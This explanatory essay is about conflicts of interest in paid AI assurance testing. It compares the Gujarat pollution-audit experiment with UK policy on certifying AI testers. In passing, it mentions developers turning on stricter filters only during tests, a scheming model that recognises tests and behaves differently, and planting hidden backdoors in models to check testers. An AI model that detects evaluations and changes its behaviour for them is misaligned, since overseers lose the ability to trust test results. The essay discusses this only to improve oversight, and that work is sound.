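A test makes an AI system safer only if the tester reports what they find and somebody acts on the report. The reliability view treats ordinary commercial testing as safety work, so it depends on both. But the company being assessed usually pays the assessor, and so has several ways to get the answer it wants.

### How a client can shape the result

Suppose a company sells hospitals a chatbot that decides which patients should see a doctor first, and wants an outside report to show to buyers. Four testers might find two, five, six and nine serious faults in it because their methods differ. If the company hires the tester known for reporting few faults, it gets a lenient report even though all four are honest.

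The company also decides what the tester sees. It can leave out conversations about children, or offer two weeks of access when a thorough test would take six. When the report arrives, the company can show it to hospitals or keep it private. A tester who objects to any of this may lose next year's contract.

Credit ratings have the same problem. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies, one that investors pay and one that the rated companies pay. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

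Some researchers doubt that auditors can stay impartial once they are closely involved with a client's interests. If they are right, changing how auditors are chosen and paid might not help much. Duflo and colleagues tested whether such changes help.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factories hired and paid the auditors themselves. The scheme's safeguards looked strong on paper. Audit teams needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the regulator recertified them every two years. No audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three consecutive years, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports.

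Judging by prices, the safeguards were failing. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on an experiment with 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four features:

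- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

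If each reading had an independent 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who invented ten readings would have none of them checked only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories under the old system. The auditors there did not know that anyone might check their work, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

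| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a result passes without looking suspiciously good. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, but 59% did according to the colleges' readings. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%.

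Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. The same firms reported more honestly under the new system, so differences in skill between firms cannot explain the result. This is also good evidence against the idea that auditors' bias is unavoidable.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and most of it was in water pollution. Capping the few most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues had evidence that those readings were genuine.

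The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because of how the regulator punished factories. Closure warnings and orders to cut off electricity made up over 70% of the regulator's actions when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but under 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even if its auditor told the truth.

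Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and in a permanent scheme the colleges might start colluding with the auditors they check. The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300, but left out some of the cost of reducing pollution. They promoted the findings to Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

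### What would work for AI

Central payment could work for AI much as it did in Gujarat. Developers of high-risk systems could pay into a fund that a regulator uses to hire their testers. Testers need time to learn how a complicated system works, so the regulator might assign each tester to a developer for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest multi-year assignments for financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books.

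Random assignment requires several testers who can do the same work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Many companies can check a hiring tool for bias, but few can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and some of those few already sell other services to the model's developer.

A developer can keep an exact copy of the model version under test, so a second tester can run the same attacks on it, whereas a factory's smoke changes from day to day. But the results are harder to interpret. Gujarat's auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants with the same procedures, while a chatbot's resistance to attack depends on the attacker, the judge and the number of attempts. Two honest testers can therefore disagree, and a regulator might be unable to tell a false report from a weak test.

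A regulator could check testers by giving them a model with a hidden backdoor. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Interpretability researchers also practise on models whose faults they already know. A tester who missed the backdoor would be either careless or not good enough, and the regulator would want to know in both cases.

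Advance notice is a problem in both fields. Gujarat's factories knew when auditors were coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day. An AI company could likewise turn on stricter filters for a test. Unannounced tests of the public product would catch this, but not a scheming model that recognises tests without being told.

The biggest difference is that Gujarat's factories were legally required to submit audits, and the regulator could shut the factories down. Most British companies that use AI have no such duty, so a company that disliked its assigned tester could go without one. A legal duty is not enough by itself, since New York's weakly enforced audit law has produced few public reports.

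A large buyer can create some of the same conditions without a new law. Advai tests the vision models that the Ministry of Defence compares in the AI Model Arena. The suppliers do not choose Advai, and the ministry wants to know which models fail. To follow the Gujarat design fully, the ministry would also need a second tester to repeat some of Advai's work.

### What the government found wrong

The UK government's 2025 roadmap focuses more on whether testers are competent than on who pays them. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but their quality is hard to judge, and no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues them. Technical standards for AI are also unfinished, so a customer may not know what a good test should include.

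Skilled staff are scarce because the work combines machine learning, law, governance and knowledge of particular industries. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance companies train auditors themselves, since outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use. It also found no clear route into the job.

Testers often can't get the information they need. Depending on the test, they may need a system's training data, its parameters, records of updates or just the documents that describe who is responsible for it. Customers worry about trade secrets, and some don't realise that their systems are risky. Others don't know what a tester needs, and fear that sharing too much will make the system less secure. The government suggests secure computing environments in which a tester can examine a system without taking a copy. AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined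 have piloted this.

### Where the 38% comes from

The roadmap's figure of 38% for AI governance tools with potentially harmful metrics comes from the World Privacy Forum's *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), which reviewed 18 tools in detail. Seven of the 18 (38.9%) "mention, recommend, or incorporate" at least one of three methods that other researchers have criticised.

Governments and international bodies published all 18 tools, most of which were guidance documents, questionnaires or frameworks. None was a commercial product like those Holistic AI sells. The seven came from Chile, India, Singapore (two), the United States, the Inter-American Development Bank and the OECD. The only British tool in the sample, a data protection toolkit, was not one of the seven.

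The criticised methods are the four-fifths rule, SHAP and LIME. The four-fifths rule sets a threshold of 0.8 for impact ratios, and Kaye and Dixon object to its "off-label" use outside the employment decisions it was written for. SHAP and LIME are attribution methods, as is Leap Labs's PIZZA.

A mention was enough for a tool to count. The American document is on the list because it gives AI Fairness 360, a free software package, as an example of guidance an organisation might consider. One of the package's several methods draws on research that uses the 80% threshold. Singapore's financial regulator warned in a document that SHAP and LIME may themselves introduce bias, but its toolkit still counted. The OECD's entire catalogue also counted, as a single tool, because 15 of its entries involved the criticised methods.

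Kaye and Dixon did not measure how often any of the seven tools caused harm. They also did not choose the 18 tools at random, and even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The figure is therefore almost no guide to the quality of the British assurance market. Their review of the British government's collection of assurance techniques is more relevant, because the collection includes commercial services. They found that some of its entries mention SHAP, but did not calculate a percentage.

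They better support the more general claim that publishers of these tools do not consistently check whether the tools work. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* adds that some of the criticised methods came from companies such as IBM, Microsoft and Google, which also build many of the systems these methods measure. A conflict of interest can therefore affect the tool as well as the person using it.

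### People, processes or firms

The government considered three ways to raise quality.

| Remedy | What an outside body would check | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or register people | An individual's skills and conduct | The UK Cyber Security Council's professional standard | Too few suitable courses and qualifications |
| Certify processes | A particular method, such as a bias audit | A certificate for following an international standard on measuring bias | Slow, expensive and hard to update |
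| Accredit firms | Whether an organisation is competent, impartial and consistent | A UKAS pilot for bodies that certify how companies manage AI | Few standards to assess firms against |

Certifying a process can be slow. In cyber security, approval under the Common Criteria, an established scheme, takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have decided that it costs too much. In AI security, new attacks could make a method out of date before it was certified. Assurance companies also combine methods differently for each customer, so a certificate for one method may be little evidence that the whole job was done well.

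The government chose to start with people because it thought the market too immature for the other two. Certifying people is less likely to lock in a particular test, since auditors can learn new methods. It also thought it was too early for a regulated profession like law or dentistry. It wanted to settle the necessary skills and a code of ethics first, then perhaps begin certification with AI auditors, whose work is relatively mature.

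The Gujarat experiment suggests a limit to this approach. The auditors there had degrees and official certificates, and could lose their right to work, yet they filed false reports until the incentives changed. Better training will help AI testers find faults, but it won't make a tester who fears losing the client more willing to report them. Accreditation addresses this problem more directly because it covers a firm's impartiality, but the firm's customers would still choose and pay it.

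### What the consortium has produced

On 8 June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, for an initial year. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the other founding members are UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two independent experts. The trade association techUK leads a group that advises on behalf of industry. AISI is not a founding member, but techUK says it is working with NPL on measurement and innovation.

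BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should deliver in its first year:

- a framework of the skills that AI assurance requires
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering the people who follow it
- a statement of the information that each kind of tester needs
- recommendations on data standards and on fitting in with other countries' rules
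- recommendations on how to expand the profession and make it official

In September the code, the skills framework and the work on information were still under way, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). By early December the consortium did not appear to have published a final version of any of them, but it has until June 2027 to do so.

The code is meant to set standards for independence, so it could deal with part of the conflict of interest, for example by requiring testers to state who paid them and what the client kept off limits. But a voluntary code binds only those who sign it, and a client who dislikes it can hire a tester who hasn't signed. The statement on information may be more useful, because a tester could cite it when a client refuses access, and a buyer could ask why a report covers less than the statement recommends.

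NPL's new Centre for AI Measurement addresses a different weakness, which is that two testers who examine the same system may not get comparable results. NPL maintains Britain's standards of measurement, and the centre is meant to develop similar standards for AI tests. If it succeeds, checks like those in Gujarat would become much more practical.

The organisations involved have their own interests. BCS has written that the roadmap reflects its members' long-standing recommendations, and a professional body could gain members and fees from a register. The government announced the consortium on the day of its AI Adoption Summit, part of an effort to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7, according to techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026). Trustworthy testing can help adoption in the long run, but in the short run an honest tester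 will sometimes advise a customer not to use a system, and a government that wants quick adoption may not welcome many such reports.

### Shared tools, public contracts and UKAS

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to play a larger part in the commercial market, with its Inspect software becoming the standard for public bodies, assurance companies and AI developers. That would make it easier for one tester to repeat another's work, and it would be less restrictive than a standard test.

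They would then use government contracts to create demand. Power networks and other critical infrastructure may need British testers who meet a particularly high standard. AISI would help define that standard, and UKAS would certify the firms that meet it, giving public bodies a list of suppliers. Being on the list could also help a firm win private customers.

Public contracts can weaken the conflict of interest. An electricity network that pays to have software tested before buying it will suffer if the tester misses a fault, whereas the software's seller may prefer not to know. This works best before the buyer has committed, because a department that has already announced a new AI service may want a reassuring report as much as a seller does.

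Certification could also favour big firms. Suppose it costs £40,000 in fees and staff time. That is 10% of annual sales for a start-up that sells £400,000 of testing a year, but 0.2% for a consultancy that sells £20 million. If public bodies hired only certified firms, the start-up would have to pay or lose those customers. Free tools such as Inspect would offset some of the cost, and the government could subsidise the rest if it wanted small suppliers.

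Setting a standard too early can also make a poor method look settled. The government recognised this danger when it decided not to certify processes for now. Programmers made the four-fifths rule look settled when they built its threshold into general fairness software. Requirements for testing AI agents could have the same effect if officials base them on the attacks that work in 2026.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that AISI would need a wider mandate, which is a political decision. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff and say it should avoid tasks such as funding research, although it already runs the £27 million Alignment Project. AISI could free up staff by doing less testing of frontier models before release, but it would then be giving up work that few others can do in order to help companies test ordinary systems.
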